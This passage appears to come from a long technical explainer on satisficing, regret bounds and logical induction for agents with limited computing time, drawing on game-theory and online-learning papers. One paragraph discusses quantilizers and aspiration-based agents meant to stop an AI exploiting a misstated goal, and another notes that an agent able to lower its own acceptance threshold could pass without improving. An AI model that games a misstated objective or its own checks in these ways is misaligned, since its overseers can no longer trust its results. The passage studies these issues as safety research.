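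Simon also worked out how a seller could choose the best aspiration level. The lowest price worth accepting today equals the average price the seller can expect after refusing today's offers and choosing well from then on. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and the seller must take whatever comes on the third day. The levels follow by working backward:

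| Day | Lowest acceptable offer | Average sale price from this day on |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Any | $15,000 |
| 2 | $15,000 | $16,250 |
| 1 | $16,250 | $16,953 |

This calculation requires the probabilities of all future offers, which real sellers rarely know. Simon expected them to start with a high price, watch what buyers offer, and adjust. Artinger and colleagues describe a study of online used-car prices in which nearly all dealers did something similar, setting a high price and cutting it at fixed intervals until the car sold. The intervals were shorter in densely populated areas, where dealers had more competitors.

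Whether such a rule is good depends on what the agent knows. Artinger and colleagues argue that satisficing usually does worse than optimizing when the agent knows all the options and probabilities and can do the calculation. Even then, the optimal rule may be an aspiration level, as with the house. When the probabilities are unknown or the calculation would take too long, a simple threshold can do better than a complicated method.

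### A rule for the agent or a test of its results

Simon's seller uses the threshold as a stopping rule. A builder or user can also use a threshold as a criterion for accepting the agent. An agent can follow its stopping rule and still fail the acceptance criterion.

Suppose the agent with three procedures follows Simon's rule, running them in order of quality and stopping at the first answer worth at least 0.5. But r2 doesn't finish until 7 seconds have passed, and by then the deadline has arrived in 70% of cases. A user who requires an answer worth at least 0.5 half of the time should therefore reject this agent and accept one that runs only r2, even though that agent's program contains no aspiration level.

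The two kinds of threshold also differ in who may change them. Simon suggested that an agent's aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, which makes it likely that the search will eventually succeed. A more persistent agent looks for new options instead of lowering its level. The user's acceptance criterion must be out of the agent's control, because an agent that could lower it could pass without improving.

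Both kinds can cover several qualities. Someone choosing a job may set a minimum salary and a minimum standard for the climate without knowing how much salary would make up for bad weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mixed approach from machine learning, in which designers optimize one measure and set thresholds for the rest. For example, they might want the most accurate classifier among those with an acceptable running time and rate of false alarms.

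### Keeping a total cost within a limit

A threshold on a single answer is easy to test, but many agents make a long series of decisions in an environment that they only partly control. Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi (2021), in *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games*, study such agents as players in a game on a finite graph. A token moves from state to state along the edges. Each state belongs either to the agent or to an opponent, who stands for everything the agent cannot control, and the owner of the current state chooses the next edge. Every edge has a whole-number cost, which may be negative. Play continues forever, and later costs count for less:

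total cost = w₀ + w₁/d + w₂/d² + ...

Here w₀, w₁ and so on are the costs in order, and d is the discount factor, a number greater than 1. If d = 2, each cost counts half as much as the one before.

The *satisficing problem* is to decide whether the agent has a strategy that keeps the total at or below a threshold v against every opponent. The optimization problem is to find the lowest total the agent can guarantee.

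Bansal and colleagues solve the satisficing problem by keeping track of one number, the *gap*, which measures how far the running cost is above the threshold. If v is a whole number, the gap after the first cost is w₀ − v, and each later cost w changes it as follows:

new gap = d × old gap + w

Multiplying by d accounts for discounting. If d = 2 and the agent is 1 over the threshold, it must save 2 on the next step to make up for it.

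Suppose d = 2, v = 3 and every cost is between −5 and 5. Saving 5 on every later step makes up for a gap of 5 but no more, so once the gap is above 5, the total is certain to exceed the threshold. Once the gap is −5 or lower, even the highest possible costs cannot push the total over the threshold. Otherwise the gap is one of the ten whole numbers from −4 to 5. If the first two costs are 5 and 1, the gaps are 2 and 5, and the agent can still succeed if it saves 5 on every later step. If the second cost is 2 instead, the second gap is 6 and the agent has failed.

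These rules define a *comparator automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that reads the costs one by one. If the threshold is not a whole number, the automaton subtracts the threshold's digits in base d one at a time, which requires more states.

The next step is to combine the automaton with the original game. Each state of the combined game pairs the token's position with the current gap. The agent meets the threshold if it never enters a state in which the gap is too large, so it no longer has to add up an infinite series. This is a *safety game*. If the total must be strictly below the threshold, the game becomes a *reachability game*, in which the agent has to reach a state from which success is certain.

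To solve the safety game, a program works backward from the pairs in which the agent has already failed. It marks a pair as lost if the opponent can move from there to a lost pair, or if all the agent's moves lead to lost pairs. It repeats this until it finds no more lost pairs. If the starting pair is unmarked, the agent can win by always moving to an unmarked pair. The unmarked pairs form a safety envelope. The program finds them beforehand, so the agent only has to look up its next move in a table, which it can do under a short deadline if the table fits in memory.

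### How much work the threshold saves

For a game with |V| states and |E| edges and a whole-number discount factor, the automaton method takes O(|V| + |E|) steps, which is linear in the size of the game. The usual method for finding the optimum is value iteration, which calculates the best total for a game of one move, then two moves, and so on. Bansal and colleagues prove that value iteration takes O(|V| × |E|) steps if every arithmetic operation takes the same time. But the numbers gain digits with each round, and including the extra work raises the total to O(|V|² × |E|). For 1,000 states and 3,000 edges, ignoring constant factors, the three formulas give 4,000, 3 million and 3 billion steps.

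Value iteration takes so long because the exact optimum can be a fraction with a very large denominator, and its estimate must be close enough to distinguish this fraction from all others. With 20 states and d = 2, the denominator can be about a million. If value iteration only has to compare the optimum with a threshold, it can stop sooner when the two are far apart. But nobody knows in advance whether they are, because the optimum is unknown.

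The short formula leaves out part of the automaton method's running time, which in full is O((|V| + |E|) × μ × n), where μ is the largest cost on any edge, ignoring signs, and n is the number of digits needed to write the threshold. Multiplying all the costs by a thousand would make the automaton about a thousand times larger, while value iteration would slow down much less. The comparison also covers only two algorithms, so it does not prove that every optimization method must be slower.

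Bansal and colleagues tested both approaches on 291 games, which they built by converting logical specifications into games and adding random costs. The games had between 3 and more than 50,000 states. Value iteration found the optimum only in games with fewer than 200 states, whereas the automaton method solved much larger ones. When they varied the threshold for a single game, value iteration's running time rose sharply as the threshold approached the optimum, while the automaton method's stayed steady. These results match the theory, though the random costs may not resemble those of real tasks.

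A threshold on discounted cost can also be the wrong requirement. Bansal and colleagues mention battery life as a natural threshold, and Bansal (2020), in *Automata-Based Quantitative Reasoning*, describes a patrolling robot that must recharge often enough to keep its battery from running out. But a unit of charge used later drains the battery as much as one used earlier. If d = 2, a robot that uses 5 units of charge on every step has a discounted total of 10, so it meets a threshold of 10 however long it runs. If its battery holds 10 units, though, it stops after two steps.

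### Combining a threshold with other goals

Agents often have to meet conditions on the order and timing of events as well as on the quality of the outcome. A robot might have to return to its charging station repeatedly, or stay out of a room until someone has unlocked the door. Computer scientists call these conditions *temporal goals*. When an agent must meet a temporal goal and also optimize the outcome, there may be no best strategy.

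*Synthesis from Satisficing and Temporal Goals* (Bansal, Kavraki and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an agent moves freely between a state with a negative reward and one with a positive reward. Its temporal goal is to keep returning to the negative state forever. Suppose the rewards are −1 and 1, and the discount factor d is 2, so each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. An agent that stayed in the positive state would earn 2 but would not meet the goal. If it visits the negative state every fifth step after the start, it earns about 1.94, and if it visits every sixth step, about 1.97. Waiting longer between visits always earns more, but the total never reaches 2, so there is no best strategy that meets the goal. Even an agent with unlimited computing power could not satisfy a requirement to choose the best one, whereas "earn at least 1.9 and meet the goal"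 is easy to satisfy.

For larger problems, the automaton method makes the combination straightforward. A second automaton checks the temporal goal, and a program combines both automata with the original game. The result is generally a *parity game*, in which the winner depends on which states occur infinitely often. Parity games are harder to solve than safety games, but many of the temporal goals robots need are simple enough that the combined game can be solved in time proportional to its size.

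The 2021 method requires the discount factor d to be a whole number, which makes agents very short-sighted. Even with d = 2, the smallest value allowed, a reward ten steps away counts for only about a thousandth of an immediate one. Bansal, Kavraki and colleagues describe a robot that has to collect groceries and keep its distance from a person in the shop. With a whole-number d, the robot takes the nearest reward and lets the person trap it. With d = 1.125, a reward ten steps away counts for about 31% of an immediate one, so avoiding the trap is worthwhile.

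With fractional discount factors, the gap is no longer always a whole number and can take infinitely many values between the two limits. The 2022 method handles discount factors of the form 1 + 1/2^k, such as 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125, by rounding the gap after every step. In this version the agent wants a reward of at least v, so the program always rounds down. The rounding lowers the calculated total by at most d × ε, where the designer chooses ε. Any strategy the program finds therefore meets the threshold. If it finds none, one may still exist, but whatever the agent does, the opponent can either hold the reward below v + d × ε or prevent the temporal goal.

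Bansal and colleagues tested the method on 27 tasks in a simulated grocery store and at a conveyor belt, and it solved almost all of them within 750 seconds each. The largest task had about 60,000 states before the program added the reward automaton. They used ε = 0.5 and a discount factor of d = 1.5, which leaves an uncertainty of up to 0.75 in the total reward. A smaller ε or a discount factor closer to 1 requires a larger automaton. Lowering d from 1.5 to 1.125 makes the automaton about 16 times as large.

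### Thresholds on probabilities

No strategy in the three-procedure example can guarantee an answer, but the requirement can set a minimum probability instead. These are the chances that each list of procedures has an answer of a given quality when it has to act:

| List | Any answer | Worth at least 0.5 | Worth at least 0.7 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0.16 |
| r2 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.25 |
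| r3 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| r1, r2 | 80% | 30% | 0% | 0.25 |
| r1, r3 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.21 |

r2 alone has the same expected reward as r1 followed by r2, but a threshold can distinguish them. If the requirement is some answer with probability at least 0.75, r1 followed by r2 passes and r2 alone fails. If it is an answer worth at least 0.5 with probability at least 0.5, only r2 passes. If it is an answer worth at least 0.7 with probability at least 0.3, only r3 passes, although its expected reward is lower than that of r2.

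Each of these requirements amounts to a fixed deadline. The chance that the real deadline has not come by time t is 1 − t/10, so an answer is available with probability p only if it is ready by

t = 10 × (1 − p)

A probability threshold of 0.75 requires an answer within 2.5 seconds, and only r1 is that fast. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.3 allow 5 and 7 seconds, which are exactly the running times of r2 and r3, respectively.

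A designer can also combine thresholds. If the agent must have some answer with probability 0.75 and one worth 0.5 with probability 0.25, the only list that qualifies is r1 followed by r2. If the second probability rises to 0.5, no list qualifies, because the agent would have to run r1 first to have an answer within 2.5 seconds, and r2 could not then finish within 5 seconds.

These verdicts can depend on tiny differences. If r2 took 5.1 seconds instead of 5, it would produce an answer 49% of the time and fail the 50% requirement, although its expected reward would fall only from 0.25 to 0.245. A designer who measures running times imprecisely should therefore choose a program that passes with some margin.

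### Objections to settling for enough

A threshold may be impossible to reach. No list in the example can have an answer with probability 0.85, so every program fails and the requirement gives no reason to prefer one to another. "Choose the best action" has the same defect, but here it is easier to discover and repair. The program that solves the game reports when no strategy meets the threshold, and in the example a short calculation is enough to show this. The builder can then lower the threshold or improve the machine. In the example, a machine a third faster would be enough, because r1 would finish in 1.5 seconds. A threshold therefore prevents a builder from meeting the requirement simply by using slow hardware.

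The threshold may also be too low. Running r1 alone meets the requirement of some answer with probability 0.75, but its expected reward is only 0.16. A designer can use the threshold to rule out unacceptable programs and then choose the remaining program with the highest expected reward.

The task itself often sets the threshold between these extremes. A battery has a certain capacity, and a homeowner may know the price below which they would rather keep the house. When the task doesn't supply a number, choosing the right level seems to require knowing what is achievable, and finding that out may be as hard as optimizing. Simon's calculation for the house seller shows how much information this can take. A designer can instead start from what existing programs achieve and raise the threshold as those programs improve.

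The most persistent objection to thresholds comes from ethics. In the 1980s the philosopher Michael Slote argued that it can be reasonable to choose less than the best, even when the best requires no extra sacrifice. In one of his examples, a person who is content after lunch declines a free snack they know they would enjoy. Slote also defended a moral theory in which an act is right if its consequences are good enough. Ben Bradley replied in 2006 that every version of this theory he considered allows people to prevent good outcomes for no reason. Under those versions, someone may go out of their way to make things worse, as long as the result is still good enough.

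The three-procedure agent can waste value in the same way. Suppose it runs r1 and stops because this meets the requirement of having some answer with probability 0.75. If it continued to r2, it would still have r1's answer whenever the deadline came early, and it would have a better one 30% of the time. Stopping after r1 gains nothing, because there is no separate penalty for computing time in this example.

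Bradley's objection is a serious problem for a theory of which acts are right, but less serious for an acceptance criterion, because accepting a program does not mean recommending it over a better one. A designer can also rule out pure waste by rejecting a program if a known alternative does at least as well at every deadline and better at some. This rule excludes r1 alone but allows r2 alone and r1 followed by r2, since each of these does better than the other at some deadlines. The agent follows a similar rule when it acts on its best finished answer. Artinger and colleagues report that people searching through options generally do the same, and that Simon later considered "best so far" a better summary of satisficing than "good enough".

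Some AI researchers want agents not to seek the highest-scoring option, even when they have time to find it. They worry that the designer has misstated the goal, in which case the highest-scoring option may be a harmful one that exploits the mistake. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, an agent that starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and picks at random from the top-scoring fraction. If the fraction is a tenth, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as in the original distribution. Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have worked on *aspiration-based* agents, which try to bring the expected total into a target range instead of maximizing it. An ordinary satisficing threshold does not protect against a misstated goal, because an agent can reach a modest score by extreme means.

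## Regret bounds and the choice of comparator

A fixed threshold makes no allowance for how hard the task turns out to be. If a delivery robot must finish every trip in 20 minutes, a robot with a good planner may fail in heavy traffic, and one with a bad planner may pass on an empty road. Regret allows for this by comparing the agent with another policy, the comparator, in the same circumstances. For a single decision,

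regret = reward of the comparator − reward of the agent

Over T decisions, or rounds, regret is the comparator's total reward minus the agent's. When researchers count losses instead of rewards, it is the agent's total loss minus the comparator's. *Playing Games with Approximation Algorithms* (Kakade, Kalai and Ligett, 2007) traces the idea to the 1950s, when James Hannan found a way to play a repeated game almost as well as the best single action, whatever the opponent did.

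### What a regret bound promises

The usual comparator is the best fixed action in hindsight, the one that would have had the lowest total loss if the agent had chosen it in every round. Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, considers an algorithm good if its regret is *sublinear*, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so the average regret per round goes to zero. For example, if regret is at most 10√T, the average is at most 1 after 100 rounds, 0.1 after 10,000 and 0.01 after a million.

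Choosing the action with the best record so far can fail badly. Suppose two actions have losses of 0.5 and 0 in the first round, 0 and 1 in the second, 1 and 0 in the third, and continue to alternate. From the second round on, the action with the better record always has a loss of 1. Over T rounds, the agent loses about T, while repeating either action would lose about T/2. Every deterministic method has this weakness, because an opponent who knows the method can predict each choice and give it the higher loss.

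Randomizing solves the problem. A standard algorithm called Hedge, which belongs to a family known as multiplicative weights, works as follows for N actions:

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose an action at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. After seeing what every action would have lost, multiply each weight by e^(−ε × loss), where ε is a small positive number.

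Hazan bounds the regret by following the total weight, which starts at N. If losses lie between 0 and 1, each round leaves at most e^(−ε × expected loss + ε²) times the previous total. Let L be the agent's expected total loss and L* the total loss of the best action. The best action ends with weight e^(−εL*), which cannot exceed the total, so

e^(−εL*) ≤ N × e^(−εL + ε²T)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

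L − L* ≤ εT + (log N)/ε

Choosing ε = √(log N / T) makes the right side equal to 2√(T log N). With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most 304, or 0.03 per round. With 1,000 actions, it is at most 526.

The bound holds for any sequence of losses, so the designer does not need to know how likely different environments are. This helps with the three-procedure agent if nobody knows when deadlines tend to fall. After each round, the agent knows when the deadline came, so it can work out what each of the five useful lists of procedures would have earned. If it runs Hedge on these lists, it comes within 0.01 of the best one, on average, after about 64,000 rounds. If deadlines always fell in the first 4 seconds, the agent would learn to favor lists that start with r1.

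### The same program against different comparators

A regret figure means little without a named comparator. In the three-procedure example, the comparator could be the agent that knows the deadline in advance, which averages 0.37, or the best list the machine can run without this information, which averages 0.25.

| List | Average regret, agent told the deadline | Largest shortfall, agent told the deadline | Average regret, best feasible list |
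|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| r2 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0 |
| r3 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| r1, r2 | 0.12 | 0.3 | 0 |
| r1, r3 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.04 |

Running r2 alone and running r1 first have the same average regret against either comparator, but their largest shortfalls differ. If the deadline falls between 5 and 7 seconds, the agent that ran r2 alone has an answer worth 0.5, while the agent that ran r1 first has one worth 0.2. A designer who wants to limit the largest shortfall should therefore choose r2 alone, although it fails the earlier requirement that the agent have some answer 75% of the time.

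Over T rounds, both programs have an expected regret of 0.12 × T against the agent that knows the deadline. This regret is linear in T, and no program on the machine can reduce it. It measures the value of knowing the deadline, so it can help a builder decide how much to pay for a system that predicts deadlines. A comparator for judging the program itself should have the same machine and the same information. Foster defines regret for AI agents against an optimal policy with full information, so even a bounded-optimal program could have large regret under it.

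A comparator can also be too weak. In an exercise credited to Claude Shannon, Hazan asks for an example of two stocks that both lose value while an investor who keeps dividing money evenly between them gets rich. Suppose one stock doubles on odd days and falls to 0.4 of its value on even days, and the other does the reverse. After 20 days, each stock is worth about 11% of its starting price. An investor who returns to an even split every morning gains 20% a day and ends with 38 times the original sum. Someone who put everything into one stock has no regret against the best single stock, despite losing 89% of the money.

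Other fields use different comparators. Control engineers compare a controller that stops optimizing early with one that finishes, and some theories of unfinished reasoning compare an agent with promises of reward that the agent has been able to test.

Sometimes the comparator is too hard to compute. *Min-Max Regret Task Allocation and Planning of Heterogeneous Multi-Robot System* (2026) plans for teams of robots that have only a partial map. Computing a plan's exact regret would require solving the whole planning problem again for every possible version of the map, so the planner instead calculates a lower bound on regret by assuming that resources are present everywhere they might be. The planner can discard a plan whose lower bound is too high, but a low bound does not prove that a plan is good.

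### When efficient learning is impossible

Hedge keeps a weight for every action, which is impractical when there are too many. Kakade and colleagues give the example of a company that delivers to the same customers every day and must choose a route before it knows the traffic. With 20 customers, there are more than 10^18 possible orders. Later extensions of Hannan's method avoid storing weights by adding random noise to the past travel times and choosing the best route for the result. But finding the best route is NP-hard, so the company may be unable to compute even yesterday's best route in time.

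An efficient algorithm can often find an answer within a known factor of the best. *Efficient Online Linear Optimization with Approximation Algorithms* (2017) cites a factor of 1.5 for this routing problem, so the company can quickly find a route that takes at most 1.5 times as long as the fastest. Kakade and colleagues therefore weaken the comparator by a factor α:

α-regret = agent's average cost − α × average cost of the best fixed action

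"Playing Games with Approximation Algorithms" shows how to turn any approximation algorithm with factor α into a learner for problems in which the cost is a weighted sum, such as the total travel time over the streets of a route. The α-regret is the amount by which the learner's average cost exceeds α times that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. For a problem with n weights, it is at most of order αn/√T after T rounds. Using the approximation algorithm in Hannan's method does not always work, so the paper develops a different method.

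With the weaker comparator, an agent can have low α-regret and still incur a large loss. If the best fixed route takes 100 minutes on average, the company can take 150 minutes every day and have zero α-regret with α = 1.5. However, if no efficient algorithm can beat a factor of α when the costs are known, no efficient learner can be expected to beat it when they are unknown. For rewards, α is below 1, and the agent has to earn a fraction α of the best reward. *Oracle-Efficient Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2025) achieves α-regret of roughly √T for rewards, with a number of calls to the approximation algorithm that grows only as log log T.

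Learning can be hard even if each round's problem is easy. *Tilted Convexity and an Exact Offline-Online Separation* (Pedramfar, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) studies families of loss functions with a parameter γ between 0 and 1. An efficient algorithm can minimize any one of the smooth functions as accurately as desired. But if a new function arrives in every round, an efficient learner can guarantee a fraction γ of what the best fixed choice achieves, and no larger fraction unless NP = RP, which would mean that efficient randomized algorithms exist for every problem in NP. The difficulty comes from the comparator, which minimizes the sum of all the functions, because a sum of easy functions can be hard to minimize.

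Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, prove a limit that does not depend on any such assumption. They give the learner an optimizer that instantly finds the best of N actions for any past losses. If the problem has no further structure, any learner still needs total computing time of order √N to guarantee an average regret below 1/2. Hedge needs time of order N, so the optimizer can reduce the time, but not enough for large problems. If an action consists of 60 yes-or-no choices, N is about 10^18 and √N is about a billion. Learning can be much faster when the losses have a helpful structure, such as the sum of travel times along a path.

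Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2026), in *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning*, show how regret depends on the computing budget. Their learner predicts yes-or-no labels over T rounds and may call an optimizer up to Q times to find the rule that best fits a set of examples. If Q is much smaller than √T, regret is at least of order T/Q, even for some very simple classes of rules. Ignoring constant factors, a learner that makes 100 calls in a million rounds must make at least 10,000 more mistakes than the best rule. If the number of calls stays fixed as T grows, regret grows linearly with T.

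Near-optimal regret is possible with a number of calls polynomial in T, where the exponent depends on the complexity of the class of rules. Attias and colleagues also give algorithms that make fewer calls but have higher regret. A wide gap remains between what these algorithms achieve and what the lower bound rules out.

### Counting the time an agent spends thinking

In these models, the next round waits until the agent has chosen. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, study environments that keep changing while the agent computes. If no action is ready, a default behavior takes over, such as standing still. Their comparator is the best policy that acts at every step, and they divide the shortfall into three parts:

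real-time regret = learning regret + inaction regret + delay regret

Learning regret comes from trying actions to find out how good they are. Inaction regret comes from steps where the default acts instead of the agent, and delay regret comes from acting on old observations.

Suppose the environment changes every 0.1 seconds and the agent needs 0.5 seconds to choose an action. The agent then controls only one step in five, and a default action is used on the other four. If the default is always a mistake, the agent loses reward on those four steps, so its regret grows in proportion to time however much it learns. A larger neural network may choose better actions but take longer, which increases the regret from default actions.

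Riemer and colleagues remove inaction regret by running several copies of the network with staggered starts. Five copies that start 0.1 seconds apart can together produce an action at every step. Each action is still half a second out of date, which does no harm if the environment is perfectly predictable. But if the most likely next state has a probability of only 0.9 in the least predictable situation, the chance of guessing five steps correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the worst-case delay regret per action is of order 1 − 0.59 = 0.41. Extra processors can't remove this delay regret. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also brings inaction regret to zero, by running the layers of a single network in parallel.

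Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, let the agent choose how long to plan before each action. In real-time versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, a small network chooses a planning time of one to four frames, and a fast policy controls the game until the plan is ready. Planning time needs no separate penalty, because the ghosts keep moving and the blocks keep falling while the agent plans. They measure total reward and do not prove a regret bound. One baseline is the same planner with a fixed planning time, a comparator that the machine can run. The agent that varied its planning time did better in all five games they tested.

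### Finite regret for satisficing learners

Hedge uses the losses of all the actions, including those it did not choose. In a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, the agent learns only the reward of the action, or arm, that it chose. If it knows nothing about the rewards beforehand, its regret against the best arm must grow at least as fast as log T.

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, show that a satisficing learner can avoid this growth if it has a suitable aspiration level R. Each arm pays 1 or 0, and the agent always chooses the arm with the highest score:

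score = number of times chosen × (average reward so far − R)

Each time the agent chooses an arm that gives a reward with probability p, the arm's score changes by p − R on average, where R is the aspiration level. The score therefore tends to rise if p is above R, and to fall until the agent switches if p is below it. If R lies halfway between the reward probabilities of the best and second-best arms, only the best arm is good enough, and total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the agent runs. The limit is about 50 for two arms with reward probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, and about 500 for 0.501 and 0.499. The proof uses some approximations, as Tamatsukuri and Takahashi acknowledge, but regret stayed below the limit in their simulations.

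The agent has to know a number between the two highest probabilities, but not which arm is best. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi call this a type of "cheating". In the example with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, an aspiration level of 0.4 could leave the agent with the worse arm forever. At 0.6, both scores keep falling, so the agent keeps switching and chooses the worse arm about 45% of the time. Regret is linear in both cases. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) points out that satisficing is equivalent to optimizing at the ideal level.

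A learner needs less knowledge if the threshold itself is the comparator. *Satisficing regret* adds up only the amounts by which the agent falls below a threshold S:

satisficing regret = sum over rounds of max(S − average reward of the chosen arm, 0)

*Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) shows that a related kind of regret can stay finite if the agent only needs a chosen level of confidence that an arm is satisfactory. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, prove finite expected satisficing regret for many kinds of bandit problem, provided that some arm is better than S. Their method first runs an ordinary learning algorithm, then repeatedly tests one of the arms it tried. It keeps that arm while a cautious estimate of its reward stays above S, and otherwise starts again. The learner doesn't need to know how good the best arm is, but the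 regret bound is larger when that arm is only slightly better than S. If no arm reaches S, the method has about the same ordinary regret as the algorithm it uses.

Satisficing regret differs from ordinary regret in that a good round cannot make up for a bad one. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2026) shows that this matters when the agent has a limited budget. Suppose one action earns 0.3 and another earns 0.9, but the budget allows the second in only half of the rounds. Alternating between them earns 0.6 on average, the best possible, so ordinary regret is zero. With a threshold of 0.6, however, the agent falls 0.3 short in every other round.

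An agent that tosses a coin in each round would have no satisficing regret under this definition, which uses expected reward. Having no regret in this sense would not help a user who needs every actual outcome to reach 0.6.

### Traps and rare disasters

Suppose an agent has to go through one of two identical doors, which lock behind it. After one door it earns 1 in every later round, and after the other it earns 0. In a second environment, the doors are swapped. Any agent chooses the wrong door with probability at least 1/2 in one of the two environments. Its expected regret there over T rounds, compared with an agent that chose correctly, is about T/2 or more. Therefore, no learner can achieve sublinear regret in every environment, even with unlimited computing power.

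The usual definition of regret can hide this failure. After the wrong door, every action earns 0, so no fixed action would have done better on the rewards the agent actually faced, and its regret is zero even though it can no longer earn anything. *Policy regret* instead compares the agent's reward with what it would have earned by acting differently from the start. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) cites a 2012 result by Raman Arora and colleagues that sublinear policy regret is generally impossible against an opponent that adapts to the agent and remembers all of the agent's past actions.

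A small average regret can also allow rare disasters. Suppose a fleet of vehicles uses Hedge to choose between two options a million times, where a crash has a loss of 1 and any other outcome has a loss of 0. The regret bound is then 2√(1,000,000 × log 2), or about 1,665. That is only 0.0017 per decision, but it allows about 1,665 more crashes than the better option would have caused. Giving crashes a larger loss does not reduce this number, because the bound rises in proportion to the largest possible loss.

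Most bounds also concern expected regret, which can be low even when a few runs go badly. Feng and colleagues discuss two popular bandit algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, whose expected regret grows only as log T. Earlier researchers proved that these algorithms still have linear regret with probability at least of order 1/T. Ignoring constant factors, if a thousand agents each make a thousand choices, about one will do badly throughout.

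### What the repairs cost

The simplest solution is to assume that traps do not exist. Theorists often do this by assuming that the agent can eventually get from any situation to any other, so that a mistake loses only the time it takes to recover. When the agent faces an opponent, they may assume that the opponent has limited memory. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, for example, assumes that the opponent can react only after a delay. The resulting bound guarantees nothing if the assumption is false, as it is for a robot that can fall down the stairs.

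The learner can also take advice from a policy that is already safe. In 2019 Vanessa Kosoy proved a regret bound for environments with traps, for a learner that occasionally hands a decision to an advisor. In the two-door example, one correct answer from the advisor would be enough. This approach requires an advisor who knows which actions are safe and can answer before the deadline.

Algorithms can also make very bad runs less likely. Feng and colleagues report that, for ordinary regret, making large losses extremely unlikely forces expected regret to grow as a power of T instead of as log T. For satisficing regret, they found a method that also makes large losses extremely unlikely but raises expected regret only by a constant. The method works only if the threshold is attainable, and it does not make any single mistake less serious.

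A separate safety constraint addresses serious mistakes directly. Foster treats safety envelopes and regret bounds as different requirements, and recommends that agents prefer reversible actions when uncertain. The designer has to know in advance which states or actions to forbid, and the constraint may exclude the action with the highest reward. In the budget problem that Feng and colleagues study, an agent that runs out of money can do nothing for the rest of the run. Their algorithm therefore plans with slightly less money than the agent has, giving up some reward to make running out unlikely.

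The comparator should obey the same constraint as the agent. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) measures agents that can be ruined against a comparator that picks the best action without considering survival. Over long periods, even the optimal policy for an agent with a small budget earned less than this comparator, because it gave up reward to avoid early ruin. Requiring low regret against that comparator would penalize the caution that kept the agent running.

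## Standards for reasoning that is never finished

An agent that must act before it finishes a calculation often has to rely on beliefs about the result. A regret bound compares the rewards of two policies but does not specify what those beliefs should be. Suppose the agent must choose between two options. The first gives a reward equal to the 10^100-th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, and the second always gives 0.6. Computing that digit is almost certainly infeasible. If nobody can predict it, the first option seems worth about 0.5, so the agent should choose the second.

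In Savage's example of a bet on a digit of π, an agent can follow ordinary decision theory only by working out the digit. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) traces this requirement to decision theory's assumption of *logical omniscience*, meaning that the agent already knows every logical consequence of what it knows.

The assumption comes from the laws of probability, which require B to be at least as probable as A if A implies B. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, et al., 2016) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. An agent that obeys those laws must then be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

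The usual argument for obeying these laws is that an agent that breaks them will accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that together are certain to lose money. But a bookmaker who knows one theorem that the agent doesn't can also construct a Dutch book. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) concludes that only a logically omniscient agent is safe from every bookmaker. The paper's solution is to protect the agent only from bookmakers whose computing time is also limited.

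### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues treat an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the agent gives the sentence a probability of 0.7 on day n, anyone can buy or sell shares in it for 70 cents that day. A slow *deductive process*, such as a program that searches for proofs, adds to a list of proven sentences over time.

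A *trader* is a strategy for choosing what to buy and sell, given the day and the prices so far. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, a trader buys one share every day, and the proof appears on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50 on shares that might be worthless, as far as anyone has proved. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1, so the trader is $5 ahead on day 10 and $500 ahead on day 1,000. The trader never risks more than $4.50, and its gains can grow without limit.

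To define this in general, take every way of labeling sentences true or false that is consistent, by simple propositional logic, with what the deductive process has proved by day n. Each labeling gives a possible value for the trader's holdings. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, over all days and all labelings, have a lower limit but no upper limit. The *logical induction criterion* is then:

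no trader whose strategy for day n takes time polynomial in n to compute exploits the market

An agent that meets this criterion is called a *logical inductor*. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet it for any deductive process. Each day their program adds more traders to a growing list, combines them into one, and looks for prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain. Such prices exist because the amounts traded must vary continuously with the prices. Without that rule, the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price. Traders would buy it at any price below 50 cents, because it would then be true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, because it would then be false.

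Several facts about the agent's beliefs follow, most of them by describing a trader that would otherwise get rich:

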